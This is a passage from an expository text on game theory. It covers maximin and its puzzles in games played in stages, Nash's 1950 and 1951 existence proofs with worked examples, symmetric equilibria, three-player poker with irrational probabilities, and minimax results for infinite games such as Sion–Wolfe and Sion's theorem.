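Their result covers generic zero-sum games, which include almost all payoff matrices and have only one equilibrium each. In these games, the only rule that meets both conditions is the one that picks the pure strategies with positive probability in the equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a rule picks only heads for each player. If we delete Row's tails as implausible, Row is certain to show heads, so Column should show tails. Column's heads is then no longer plausible, which violates inheritance. Every other rule fails in a similar way unless it picks both heads and tails for both players.

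The general proof uses the same idea. If we delete only Column's implausible strategies, Row's plausible strategies stay plausible by inheritance. By rationality, they are all best responses to the same belief about Column's plausible strategies. Deleting only Row's implausible strategies gives a corresponding belief for Column. In a two-player game, a belief about the opponent has the form of a mixed strategy, and the two beliefs form an equilibrium.

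Brandl and Brandt still assume that both players understand that judgments of plausibility persist after deletions. Their result doesn't determine how often players should use each of their plausible strategies, so it gives Row no reason to prefer an even mix in matching pennies to always showing heads. It does limit a player who tries to exploit the other to the strategies used in equilibrium.

That limit is open to question. Suppose Row has a third option in matching pennies that wins 2 against heads and loses 3 against tails. Row never uses it in equilibrium. But if Column shows heads 80% of the time, the third option earns Row 1 per round on average, while showing heads earns 0.6. If Row is confident of this bias and follows Kadane and Larkey, Row will choose the third option. Inheritance excludes it because Column has no reason to show heads if Column considers only this option plausible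 for Row.

### Mistakes that go unpunished

Some maximin strategies take less advantage of an opponent's mistakes than others. Ponssard (1974) gives a simple example in *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*. Row can end the game at once with a payoff of 0, or let Column decide whether Row wins or loses a penny. Column should make Row lose. But planning to decide by tossing a fair coin is also optimal for Column, because it holds Row to 0 on average, which is the value of the game.

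In another of Ponssard's examples, Column has to plan ahead to punish a mistake. Row sees a white card and a black card, one at a time and in random order, and announces the colour of each, truthfully or not. After each announcement, Column says whether it is correct. Neither player learns the payoffs until the end. Row's payoffs in each round are:

| | Column: "correct" | Column: "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
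| **Row: truth** | 0 | 1 |
| **Row: lie** | 1 | −1 |

In a single round, Column holds Row to 1/3 by saying "correct" with probability 2/3. Doing this in both rounds holds Row to 2/3, which is the value of the two-round game. But if Row says "white" twice, Column knows that one announcement was false. Row still gets 2/3 because Column's strategy doesn't use this information.

A different optimal strategy does exploit Row's mistake of naming the same colour twice. Column says "correct" with probability 1/3 in the first round. In the second, Column always says "correct" if Row names the other colour, and says it with probability 1/3 if Row repeats the first. Row then gets 2/3 by telling the truth twice or lying twice, but only 1/3 by naming the same colour twice. Column has to start playing this way in the first round, before Row has made the mistake.

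Ponssard cites a general result that each player has an optimal strategy that does strictly better than the value against every pure strategy the opponent never uses in optimal play. This is a good reason to choose carefully among maximin strategies, but it doesn't help Row if Column shows heads 60% of the time. Column's optimal strategy uses both heads and tails, and Row's only maximin strategy earns zero against any mixture of them.

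To win more from an opponent's mistake, a player must guess why the opponent made it. In the dilemma Ponssard describes, the player can either treat the opponent as "tricky" and keep to optimal strategies, or treat them as "stupid" and respond to a guess about the mistake. That guess would no longer make sense if the opponent knew about the response.

### Plans that look worse during the game

Even two experts face a difficulty if one of them learns something partway through a game. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) doubted that the minimax solution is satisfactory for games played in stages, though they did not dispute that it is for a game given as a payoff matrix. If players remember what they have seen and done, we can turn an optimal mixed strategy for the matrix into probabilities for each decision during the game, and the usual conclusion was that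 players would do well to follow them.

*Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy* (Kono, 2013) gives an example in which chance decides whether Row gets to move, and Column then chooses without knowing what chance or Row has done. To illustrate the problem with our own payoffs, suppose that half the time the players play matching pennies. The other half, Row has no move and receives 1 if Column shows heads and 0 if tails. Only Row knows which case has occurred.

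Column has a reason to favour tails, because Column loses nothing by showing tails when Row has no move. To make tails less attractive, Row's optimal plan is to show heads only a quarter of the time in matching pennies. Row then averages −½ there if Column shows heads and +½ if Column shows tails. Over the whole game, Row averages ½(−½) + ½(1) = ¼ if Column shows heads and ½(½) + ½(0) = ¼ if Column shows tails. The plan therefore guarantees Row an average of ¼, and no other plan guarantees as much.

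Now suppose Row learns that the game is matching pennies. Row's plan risks an average loss of half a penny, while an even mix of heads and tails would guarantee an average of zero. The plan's probabilities also depend on how likely the other case was, even though Row knows it has not occurred. Kono reports that Aumann and Maschler also found this strange.

If Row always switches to an even mix and Column foresees this, Column can always show tails, which lowers Row's average payoff over the whole game from ¼ to 0. But the entire loss comes from the cases in which Row has no move. Once Row knows that they have a move, it is hard to see why that loss should matter to them.

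Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, shows the same conflict in a simplified poker game. Row receives a high or low card with equal probability and can then raise or drop out for a payoff of 0. Column sees the raise but not the card. Column loses 1 if it folds. If it calls, it loses 3 when Row's card is high and wins 2 when it is low. Row can also make a smaller raise, but never does in optimal play.

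Column's optimal strategy after the larger raise is to fold with probability 2/3 and call with probability 1/3. If Row has raised with a high card, Column loses an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3, when folding would have limited the loss to 1. But if Column always folded, Row would raise with every card and win 1 per game. The optimal strategy limits Row to an average of 5/6. If Row raises only with high cards, Row wins an average of 5/3 per raise but raises in only half the games, which gives an average of 5/6 per game.

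Aumann and Maschler's paper drew replies in the same journal. P. T. Taylor defended minimax in 1972. Davis (1974), in *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, took up Aumann and Maschler's questions about matters that he said "had long been considered settled". Aumann and Maschler answered both critics in *Response to Taylor's "Resolution of a Paradox"* (1974).

A more recent paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014), explains how such conflicts can arise. It considers a person who knows only that the true probabilities belong to a certain set, and who prepares for the worst of them, as if a hostile bookie chose the probabilities. If the bookie chooses before the person learns something new, one strategy is optimal both before and after the news. If the bookie chooses afterwards, the bookie can also use the news, and a different strategy may be optimal,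 again both before and after. Conflicts can arise when people confuse the two games, although each game is consistent on its own.

Similarly, in the poker game, the limit of 1 is Column's best guarantee against a Row who cares only about games that include a raise. But Row actually wants a high average over all games. If Row raises only with high cards, Column loses more on average when Row raises, but Row raises less often.

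This explains why the two calculations disagree, but Column's optimal strategy still does not give the best available guarantee after a raise. Ponssard points out that it is still a best response to Row's optimal strategy, which is to raise with every high card and two-thirds of low ones. Row's card is then high in 3/5 of raises, so calling loses Column an average of 3/5 × 3 − 2/5 × 2 = 1, the same as folding. This conflict does not arise in games of perfect information, because backward induction finds the best guarantee at every position. In other games, a player who follows an optimal strategy to the end may have to rely on a belief about the opponent's strategy, and the guarantee argument was supposed to make such beliefs unnecessary.

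## Nash equilibrium and the proof that every finite game has one

A maximin strategy protects a player against the most damaging reply, but outside two-player zero-sum games the other players may have no reason to make that reply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern analyzed games with more than two players through coalitions and binding agreements. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), von Neumann and Morgenstern's proposed solution, the stable set, does not exist for every game. Nash studied games without binding agreements and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

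### The definition and a test for it

Let s = (s₁, …, sₙ) be a profile of mixed strategies for n players, and let uᵢ(s) be player i's expected payoff. We write (s; rᵢ) for the profile that results when player i switches to rᵢ and everyone else keeps to s. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s; rᵢ) for every player i and every mixed strategy rᵢ.

The definition covers only changes by one player at a time. Several players might still all gain by changing strategies together, as both players could in Nash's example where b dominates a and β dominates α.

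Each player can switch to infinitely many mixed strategies, but to test whether a profile is an equilibrium, it is enough to check the finitely many pure ones. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it uses, so it can equal the highest pure-strategy payoff only if every pure strategy it uses gives that payoff. By Nash's test, a profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that any player uses with positive probability is a best response to the others' strategies.

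Every player has to pass the test, a requirement that Rasmusen (2001) notes is missing from Nash's wording. In matching pennies, if Row always shows heads and Column mixes evenly, Row passes the test but Column fails, because Column could win a penny every round by always showing tails.

### The indifference rule

It follows from the test that all the pure strategies a player uses in equilibrium earn the same payoff, and that no unused one earns more. This indifference rule lets us calculate mixed equilibria. One of Nash's examples is a game that is not zero-sum:

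| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, −3 | −4, 4 |
| **b** | −5, 5 | 3, −4 |

No cell is an equilibrium. From (a, α), Column would switch to β, then Row to b, then Column to α, and then Row back to a. Both players must mix in any equilibrium, because each has a single best response to either of the other's pure strategies.

If Row plays a with probability p, Column earns −3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 8p from α and 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4 from β. These are equal when p = 9/16. If Column plays α with probability q, Row earns 5q − 4(1 − q) = 9q − 4 from a and −5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 8q from b. These are equal when q = 7/17. With these probabilities, Row gets −5/17 on average and Column gets ½.

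We found each player's probability using only the other player's payoffs, so, oddly, raising one of Row's payoffs can change Column's mixture but not Row's. Suppose Row's payoff in the top left cell rises from 5 to 50. Row still plays a with probability 9/16, because Column's payoffs have not changed, but Column now plays α with probability 7/62, or about 11% of the time instead of 41%. Row's average payoff rises to about 2.1, entirely because of the higher payoff in that cell and Column's new mixture. In the campaign game, Row's own mixture did change when one of Row's payoffs rose, but only because raising Row's payoff in a zero-sum game lowers Column's.

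Row can play 9/16 without trying to make Column indifferent. At q = 7/17, every mixture gives Row the same expected payoff, so Row has no incentive to choose 9/16 in particular. But if Row chose any other probability, Column would no longer be willing to mix.

People who use the rule sometimes forget to check the unused strategies. Suppose Row has a third option in matching pennies that wins 3 against heads and loses 2 against tails. If both players mix heads and tails evenly, heads and tails each earn Row zero on average, but the third option earns ½, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

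### The 1950 proof: following best responses

The mathematician Solomon Lefschetz submitted Nash's first proof to the National Academy of Sciences in November 1949, fourteen months after Nash arrived at Princeton as a graduate student. In it, Nash wrote that one profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

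The best-response correspondence assigns to each strategy profile the set of all profiles in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies in the original profile. This set is called the profile's image. The correspondence differs from an ordinary function because an image can contain more than one profile. To prove that an equilibrium exists, we have to show that some profile belongs to its own image.

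A graph of matching pennies shows why an equilibrium should exist. It plots Row's probability of heads, p, against Row's new probability of heads after Column best responds to p and Row best responds to Column. If p is below ½, Column shows heads, so Row's new probability is 1. If p is above ½, Column shows tails, so Row's new probability is 0. If p is exactly ½, Column may do anything, including mixing evenly, so Row's new probability can be any number from 0 to 1. The graph is therefore a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at p = ½, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the new probability equals the old one, crosses the graph only in the middle of the vertical drop.

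Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem extends this picture to any number of dimensions. It applies to a correspondence from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set to itself. If every image is non-empty and convex, and the correspondence has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own image. The best-response correspondence meets these conditions for the following reasons.

1. The set of profiles has the right shape. A player with two pure strategies chooses a point on a line segment, and a player with three chooses a point in a triangle. A profile combines one such point for each player. In matching pennies, the profiles form a square.
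2. Every image is non-empty. Each player has finitely many pure strategies, so at least one of them earns the most against the others.
3. Every image is convex. If two mixed strategies are both best responses to the same profile, each earns the maximum. Expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so any weighted average of the two also earns the maximum.
4. The graph is closed. Suppose profiles P₁, P₂, … approach P, each Qₖ counters Pₖ, and the Qₖ approach Q. For each k, no alternative earns a player more against Pₖ than the strategy in Qₖ does. Payoffs vary continuously, so the same is true of Q and P in the limit, and Q counters P.

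Convexity rules out gaps within an image, like the gap that would appear if Row could respond only with heads or tails at p = ½. A closed graph means that a strategy that remains a best response as p approaches a limit is also a best response at that limit. As Column's probability of heads falls towards ½, Row's best response is always to show heads, and this is still a best response at ½. Many other strategies also become best responses at ½, which the theorem allows.

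### The 1951 proof: adding weight to better strategies

Nash's 1950 proof uses Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem. His 1951 proof uses Brouwer's theorem itself, but he may have found this proof first. In a footnote to the 1950 paper, he thanked David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem to simplify the proof, which implies that he already had a different one. In an interview with Raussen and Skau (2016), *Interview with Abel Laureate John F. Nash Jr*, he recalled telling von Neumann at a blackboard that he had used Brouwer's theorem.

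Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous function from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point fixed. In one dimension, this holds because a continuous curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal. Convexity matters in higher dimensions, since rotating a flat ring a quarter turn about its center moves every point.

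Best responses don't give a continuous function. In matching pennies, Row's best response jumps from tails to heads as Column's probability of heads rises past ½. Nash therefore used a continuous adjustment, which Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, call a "better response map".

Take one player, who uses pure strategy a with probability x(a). The gain from a is the amount by which it would improve on the player's current payoff, or zero if it would not:

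g(a) = max(0, payoff from a − current payoff).

Let G be the sum of these gains over all the player's pure strategies. The map changes the probability of a to

x′(a) = (x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G).

It does this for every player at once. Adding the gains raises the total from 1 to 1 + G, and dividing by 1 + G brings it back to 1, so the result is a mixed strategy. The map is continuous because it involves only sums, products, maxima and division by a number that is at least 1.

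Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads with probability 3/4. Row's current payoff is ½ × ½ = ¼. Always showing heads would earn Row ½, a gain of ¼, and tails would earn −½, so its gain is zero. Row's new probability of heads is

(3/4 + 1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

Column's current payoff is −¼. Heads would earn Column −½, and tails would earn +½, a gain of ¾. Column's new probability of heads is

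(3/4 + 0) / (1 + 3/4) = 3/7.

So the map moves (3/4, 3/4) to (4/5, 3/7). Both players have shifted towards what would have been better against the other's old strategy.

Any equilibrium stays where it is, because no pure strategy offers a gain and the map adds nothing. We also need the converse, that a profile the map leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium. Consider any player in such a profile. Among the pure strategies the player uses, let a be one that earns least. It cannot earn more than the player's average, so g(a) = 0, and its new probability is x(a)/(1 + G). Since the profile does not change,

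x(a) = x(a) / (1 + G).

But x(a) is positive, so G must be zero. This player therefore cannot gain by switching to any pure strategy or any mixture of them. The same is true of every player, so the profile is an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map leaves some profile unchanged, so every finite game has an equilibrium. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) carries out this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

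In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is (½, ½), where both players show heads half the time. If Column showed heads more often than that, Row's best response would be to always show heads, but Column would then do better by always showing tails. Similar reasoning rules out the other cases.

The map is used to prove that an equilibrium exists, but applying it repeatedly may not lead to one. In matching pennies, it moves (0.51, 0.5) to about (0.51, 0.49), which is farther from the equilibrium at (½, ½). Close to the equilibrium, each application multiplies the distance by about √2. Becker and colleagues found that the map behaves in one of three ways in games with two players and two strategies each, and this is one of them.

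*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a shorter proof that doesn't require constructing a map. Suppose we attach an arrow to each point of a closed, bounded and convex set, and the arrows vary continuously. Brouwer's theorem implies that at some point, no move within the set makes progress in the arrow's direction. In a game, we attach to each strategy profile an arrow whose coordinates are the payoffs of all the players' pure strategies against it. When one player changes strategy, the progress along the arrow equals that player's gain, because payoffs are linear. So at the profile where no progress is possible, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

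### What the proofs assume

In a finite game, every player always has a best response to the others' strategies, but an infinite game may have no equilibrium. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, either player could win almost every time against any given strategy by naming a large enough number. They can't both win almost every time, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

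Allowing mixed strategies makes the set of strategy profiles convex. With only pure strategies, matching pennies has four separate profiles, and a map that sends each one to the next in a cycle has no fixed point.

Linearity is the assumption most open to doubt, since it comes from expected utility theory. Without it, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose Row slightly dislikes randomising in matching pennies, so we subtract kp(1 − p) from Row's expected payoff, where p is the probability that Row plays heads and k is a small positive number. This penalty is zero for a pure strategy and largest for an even mix. If Column mixes evenly, heads and tails each earn Row zero, but any mixture of them earns less. Row's only best responses are therefore p = 0 and p = 1, which do not form a convex set. The game has no equilibrium, because Row's best responses are always pure and Column has a pure reply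 that beats each of them.

The 1951 proof fails at a different step. At (½, ½), Row's payoff is now −k/4, and Row would gain k/4 by switching to either pure heads or pure tails. The map adds the same weight to both, so it leaves Row's probabilities at ½ even though Row would do better by switching. This cannot happen with linear payoffs, because some strategy in the mixture must earn no more than the average.

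### From games back to fixed points

Nash's theorem depends on fixed-point theorems, and fixed points can in turn be derived from equilibria. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents a simple version of this derivation. Given a continuous function f from a cube to itself, Alice and Bob each choose a point in the cube. Alice wants her point to be close to Bob's, and Bob wants his to be close to f of Alice's point. In any equilibrium they choose the same point x, and f(x) = x.

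Alice and Bob have infinitely many pure strategies, so Nash's theorem for finite games does not cover them directly. In *From Imitation Games to Kakutani*, McLennan and Tourky (2005) prove Kakutani's more general theorem using only finite two-player games. Let F be a correspondence that satisfies Kakutani's conditions. Suppose we already have points x₁, …, xₘ and a point yⱼ in each F(xⱼ). A mover and an imitator each pick one of x₁, …, xₘ. The imitator earns 1 for matching the mover and 0 otherwise. If the mover picks xᵢ and the imitator picks xⱼ, the mover loses the squared distance between xᵢ and yⱼ.

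Take an equilibrium of this game, and let the next point, xₘ₊₁, be the average of the yⱼ weighted by the imitator's probabilities. The mover's expected loss from xᵢ is the squared distance from xᵢ to xₘ₊₁, plus an amount that is the same for every i. The mover therefore uses only the points nearest to xₘ₊₁. The imitator uses only points that the mover uses, since any other point would never match. So xₘ₊₁ is an average of points from the images of its nearest neighbours.

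We then add xₘ₊₁ to the list and repeat. Because the set is bounded, the points have a limit point, and the nearest neighbours around it become arbitrarily close. Because the graph is closed and the images are convex, this limit point belongs to its own image.

Deriving Kakutani's theorem from the existence of two-player equilibria would be circular if we needed the theorem to prove that those equilibria exist. McLennan and Tourky prove it without the theorem, by following a path along the edges of a geometric figure until it ends at an equilibrium. Their argument adapts methods from the 1960s, including a 1964 algorithm by Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson. In a review of that algorithm, Aumann mentioned "a long-standing suspicion that there must be an algebraic existence proof lurking". The two-player result implies Kakutani's theorem, which then gives equilibria for any finite number of players.

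### Symmetric equilibria

At Gale's suggestion, Nash also studied games with symmetries. A symmetry relabels the pure strategies, and possibly the players, without changing the payoffs. A profile is symmetric if every symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged. Nash proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium.

Nash reused his 1951 map to show that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. If every player mixes evenly over all their pure strategies, relabelling changes nothing, so at least one symmetric profile exists. The set of symmetric profiles is closed, and it is convex because an average of two symmetric profiles is also symmetric. The map depends only on payoffs and probabilities, not on labels, so it sends symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. Brouwer's theorem therefore applies within this set and gives a symmetric equilibrium.

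Symmetry sometimes solves a game without any calculation. In rock, paper, scissors, we can replace rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock for both players without changing who wins. A symmetric profile must stay the same under this replacement, so each player must choose each move with probability 1/3. Every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, so this profile must be one.

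When all players have the same options and payoffs, Nash's result gives an equilibrium in which they all use the same mixed strategy. Suppose two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge, and each can go or wait. If only one goes, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, each gets −4. When the other driver goes with probability g, going earns 2(1 − g) − 4g = 2 − 6g on average and waiting earns g. These are equal at g = 2/7, so the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver goes with probability 2/7.

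Each driver's average payoff is then 2/7. Both would do better in an equilibrium where one goes and the other waits, but they need some way to decide who goes. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries is in general as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point, although there is an efficient method for two-player zero-sum games.

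### Three-player poker and irrational probabilities

Nash and Lloyd Shapley solved a simplified poker game that is zero-sum but has three players, so the minimax theorem does not cover it. The deck is large, with equal numbers of high and low cards. Each player puts in two chips and receives one card. The players then take turns either passing or opening with a bet of two chips. Once someone opens, each of the others can call by betting two chips or drop out. If nobody opens, the players take back their chips. Otherwise, the players with the highest cards among those who bet share the pot.

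In the only equilibrium, nobody calls with a low card, and the first player never opens with one. Players with a high card always bet at their last opportunity. That leaves four probabilities:

| Decision | Probability |
|---|---|
| First player opens with a high card | 0.308 |
| Second player opens with a high card after a pass | 0.826 |
| Second player opens with a low card after a pass | 0.044 |
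| Third player opens with a low card after two passes | 0.635 |

The first player usually passes with a high card. Opening wins 4 chips if both opponents have low cards, 1 chip if one of them has a high card, and nothing if both do. The average is ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 chips. Passing earns the same on average, because it gives the other players a chance to bluff and lose.

The indifference rule also applies to the third player's bluff. After two passes, opening with a low card wins 4 chips if both opponents have low cards and loses 4 if either has a high card, since that opponent will call. Passing earns nothing, so the third player is indifferent only if both opponents have low cards half the time. By the table's probabilities, a first player who has passed has a low card 59.1% of the time and a second player who has passed has one 84.6% of the time, and multiplying these gives the required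 50%.

The third player does best from the game, winning 0.243 chips per round on average. The first loses 0.147 and the second loses 0.096.

To find the third player's point of indifference, we had to multiply probabilities that depend on two different opponents' strategies. With two players, such products do not arise. Once we know which pure strategies each player uses, the indifference conditions are linear equations. If the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, at least one equilibrium therefore has probabilities that are also whole numbers or fractions. With three players, the equations can be quadratic or worse. In the poker game, the first player's probability of opening with a high card, α, satisfies

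5α² − 21α + 6 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is α = (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. Because 321 is not a perfect square, α is irrational, although every payoff in the game is a whole number or a simple fraction. A player drawing numbered tickets from an urn, as von Neumann imagined, could not produce this probability exactly with any finite number of tickets.

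## Infinite games and the conditions for existence

Von Neumann's and Nash's theorems cover games in which every player has finitely many pure strategies. A firm setting a price or a bidder choosing a bid has infinitely many if we treat money as continuous. Some infinite games still have a value or an equilibrium and others have neither, depending on a few properties that every finite game has.

### Naming the larger integer

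The game in which two players each name a positive integer and the larger number wins has no equilibrium, as we have seen, and it has no value either. In *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, Holzman (2023) breaks ties in Row's favour and gives Row a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so Row's expected payoff is Row's probability of winning.

Mixing protects neither player, because whatever mixed strategy one player uses, the other can name a number that is almost certain to be larger. For example, if Row names the number n with probability 1/2ⁿ, Column can name 11, and Row then wins with probability 1/1,024. The maximin value is therefore 0 and the minimax value is 1, which is the widest gap these payoffs allow.

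(In an infinite game, a player may be able to approach a payoff without reaching it. The maximum in each definition then becomes a supremum, the smallest number that no available payoff exceeds, and the minimum becomes an infimum, the largest number that no available payoff falls below.)

If the larger integer game didn't allow numbers above 1,000, both players would name 1,000. Raising the limit raises the best choice, and with no limit there is no best choice. Holzman proved that if a game in which every outcome is a win or a loss has no value, then that game, or a smaller one made by deleting some of its strategies, is the larger integer game with its strategies relabelled.

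### A game on the unit square

The numbers need not be unbounded for the value to disappear. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which Row chooses a number x from 0 to 1 and Column chooses a number y from 0 to 1. Row's payoff is

- +1 if y < x or y > x + ½
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½
- −1 if x < y < x + ½.

So Column wins by choosing a larger number than Row, but not larger by more than ½. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) point out in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* that the game also describes a contest in which two commanders divide their troops between two battlefields and one commander has a head start.

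Row can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If Column's number lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, Row loses with 0 and wins with 1, for an average of 1/3. If Column chooses 1, Row wins with 0 and draws with 1, again for an average of 1/3. Column's other choices are better for Row.

Row cannot guarantee more than 1/3. Let a be the probability that Row chooses a number below ½. If a is at most 1/3, Column chooses 1, which loses only to numbers below ½, so Row gets at most a. If a is more than 1/3, Column chooses a number below ½ but close enough to it to beat almost all of Row's numbers below ½. Row then gets about (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a, which is less than 1/3.

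Column can hold Row to 3/7 by choosing ¼ with probability 1/7, ½ with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. Row's best replies are 0, 1 and any number strictly between ¼ and ½, and each earns 3/7. To show that Column can do no better, let c be the probability that Column chooses 1 and b the probability that Column chooses a number below ½.

- If c is at most 4/7, Row chooses 1 and earns 1 − c, which is at least 3/7.
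- If c is more than 4/7 and b is at most 1/7, Row chooses 0 and earns at least c − b, which is more than 3/7.
- If c is more than 4/7 and b is more than 1/7, Row chooses a number just below ½. This beats 1 and almost all of Column's numbers below ½, so Row earns at least about 2(b + c) − 1, which is more than 3/7.

The gap between 1/3 and 3/7 comes from the numbers just below ½. The payoff jumps at ½, so Column wants to stay below it. Choosing ½ only draws with Row's 0, while any smaller positive number beats 0. Row also has a reason to stay below ½, because ½ only draws with Column's 1. Each player would like to choose the largest number below ½, but no such number exists, so the player who chooses second, knowing the other's probabilities, can always get closer. If both players could use only the numbers ½ − 1/n, they would be playing the larger integer game, apart from the ties.

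Aspect and Ewerhart tested this explanation by restricting players to a grid that divides the interval into an even number of equal steps. The value is 1/3 if only Row has to use the grid and 3/7 if only Column does. If both do, it is 2/5, because the grid has a largest number below ½ and both players can choose it. The value stays at 2/5 however fine the grid becomes, so someone solving the game by computer on finer and finer grids might conclude that the infinite game has value 2/5.

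Small changes to the game also remove the gap. Replacing the ½ in the rules with a slightly larger number gives the game a value of 1/3, and replacing it with a slightly smaller one gives a value of ½. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe’s Game*, changed the payoff at a single point, making it a draw when Row chooses 1 and Column chooses 0. Both players can then choose 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability, and no deviation changes the average payoff of 1/3. In the original game, Row could earn 2/3 against this mixture by always choosing 1.

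In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a 1977 result by Stef Tijs that a two-player zero-sum game has approximate equilibria for every positive amount exactly when it has a value. A game without a value therefore has no approximate equilibria once the allowed gain is small enough.

### Sion's theorem

A year after the counterexample, Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, gave conditions that rule such gaps out. Let X and Y be the players' strategy sets and f(x, y) Row's payoff. The sets are convex subsets of linear topological spaces, which are vector spaces with a suitable notion of closeness, and at least one of the sets is compact. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded. Suppose also that

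- for every y, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x
- for every x, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y.

Then the maximin and minimax values are equal:

sup over x of [ inf over y of f(x, y) ] = inf over y of [ sup over x of f(x, y) ].

Quasi-concavity in x means that, for every number c, the strategies that earn Row at least c against a given y form a convex set. Upper semicontinuity means this set is closed, so the payoff may jump up at a limit but may not drop there. The conditions on y are the same, with "at most c" in place of "at least c". The theorem applies directly to the strategies in X and Y, without further mixing.

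The proof for the case where both sets are compact shows how the conditions work together. Suppose some number c lies strictly between the two values. Then for every y, Row has a reply that earns more than c. Lower semicontinuity ensures that each such reply still earns more than c if y changes slightly, so by compactness there is a finite set of Row's replies that includes one earning more than c against any given y. Similarly, there is a finite set of Column's replies that includes one keeping the payoff below c against any given x. Sion then used a combinatorial theorem about simplices, together with convexity and the two quasi-conditions, to find a mixture x₀ of Row's replies and a mixture y₀ of Column's for which f(x₀, y₀) is both less than c and greater than c. This is impossible, so no such c exists.

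If any one condition is removed, the maximin and minimax values can differ. We have already seen this in a game of Calder's where Row can choose only −1 or 1, so Row's set is not convex. The other conditions need new examples.

Without compactness, the two values of a game can differ. Suppose Row names a number x and Column a number y, each from 0 upwards, and Row's payoff is x − y, capped at +1 and −1. This payoff is continuous, and it satisfies both quasi-conditions because it only rises with x and only falls with y. But whoever chooses second can name a number larger by 1, so the value is −1 if Row chooses first and +1 if Column does. If we limit Row to numbers up to 100, Column can name 101 and win whoever chooses first, so both values are −1. Only one of the two sets needs to be compact for the values to agree. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, adds that a player whose own set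 is compact also has an optimal strategy, while a player whose set is not compact might only be able to approach the value.

Without quasi-concavity, the order of play can matter. Suppose Row chooses x and Column chooses y, both from 0 to 1, and Row's payoff is (x − y)². If Row chooses first, Column copies the number and Row gets 0. If Column chooses first, Column's best choice is ½, and Row gets ¼ by choosing 0 or 1. Numbers between 0 and 1 earn Row less than ¼ against ½, so the set of replies that earn at least ¼ is not convex.

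Sion himself gave an example showing why semicontinuity is needed. Both players again choose a number from 0 to 1. Column wins by choosing 0 when Row's number is below ½, or by choosing 1 when Row's number is ½ or more. Row wins in every other case. Row's payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Whoever chooses second can win, so the value is 0 if Row chooses first and 1 if Column does. The payoff violates the semicontinuity condition only when Column chooses 1, because Row then wins with every number below ½ but the payoff drops from 1 to 0 at ½ itself.

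### Mixed strategies and games with more players

Mixed strategies can supply the convexity that a game lacks. In the game with payoff (x − y)², Row can choose 0 and 1 with equal probability, which gives an expected payoff of at least ¼ against every y. Column can keep Row's payoff to at most ¼ by choosing ½, so the game has a value of ¼ in mixed strategies.

Jean Ville had already proved in 1938 that this works for every continuous payoff function on compact sets (Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán, 2002, *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*). *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extended the result to any number of players, showing that a game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if every player's set of pure strategies is compact and all the payoffs are continuous. The minimax theorem for continuous zero-sum games is a special case. Unlike Sion,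 Glicksberg needed no condition on the shape of the payoff function, because expected payoffs are linear in each player's mixed strategy.

For zero-sum games, linearity also allows a weaker condition than continuity. Sion restates a theorem of Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan for linear payoffs that requires only one player's set to be compact and the payoff to be semicontinuous in that player's strategy. The Sion–Wolfe game does not meet even this condition because its draws lie between wins and losses, but awarding all the draws to one player fixes this. If Row wins them, Row always chooses 1 and the value is 1. If Column wins them, Row chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, Column chooses ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the value is 0.

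A game also has a Nash equilibrium without further mixing if each player's strategy set is compact and convex, and each player's payoff is continuous in the whole strategy profile and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. Sorin credits this general theorem to Nash, Glicksberg and Fan. Sorin identifies joint continuity as the main difference from Sion's theorem, which requires only semicontinuity in each variable separately.

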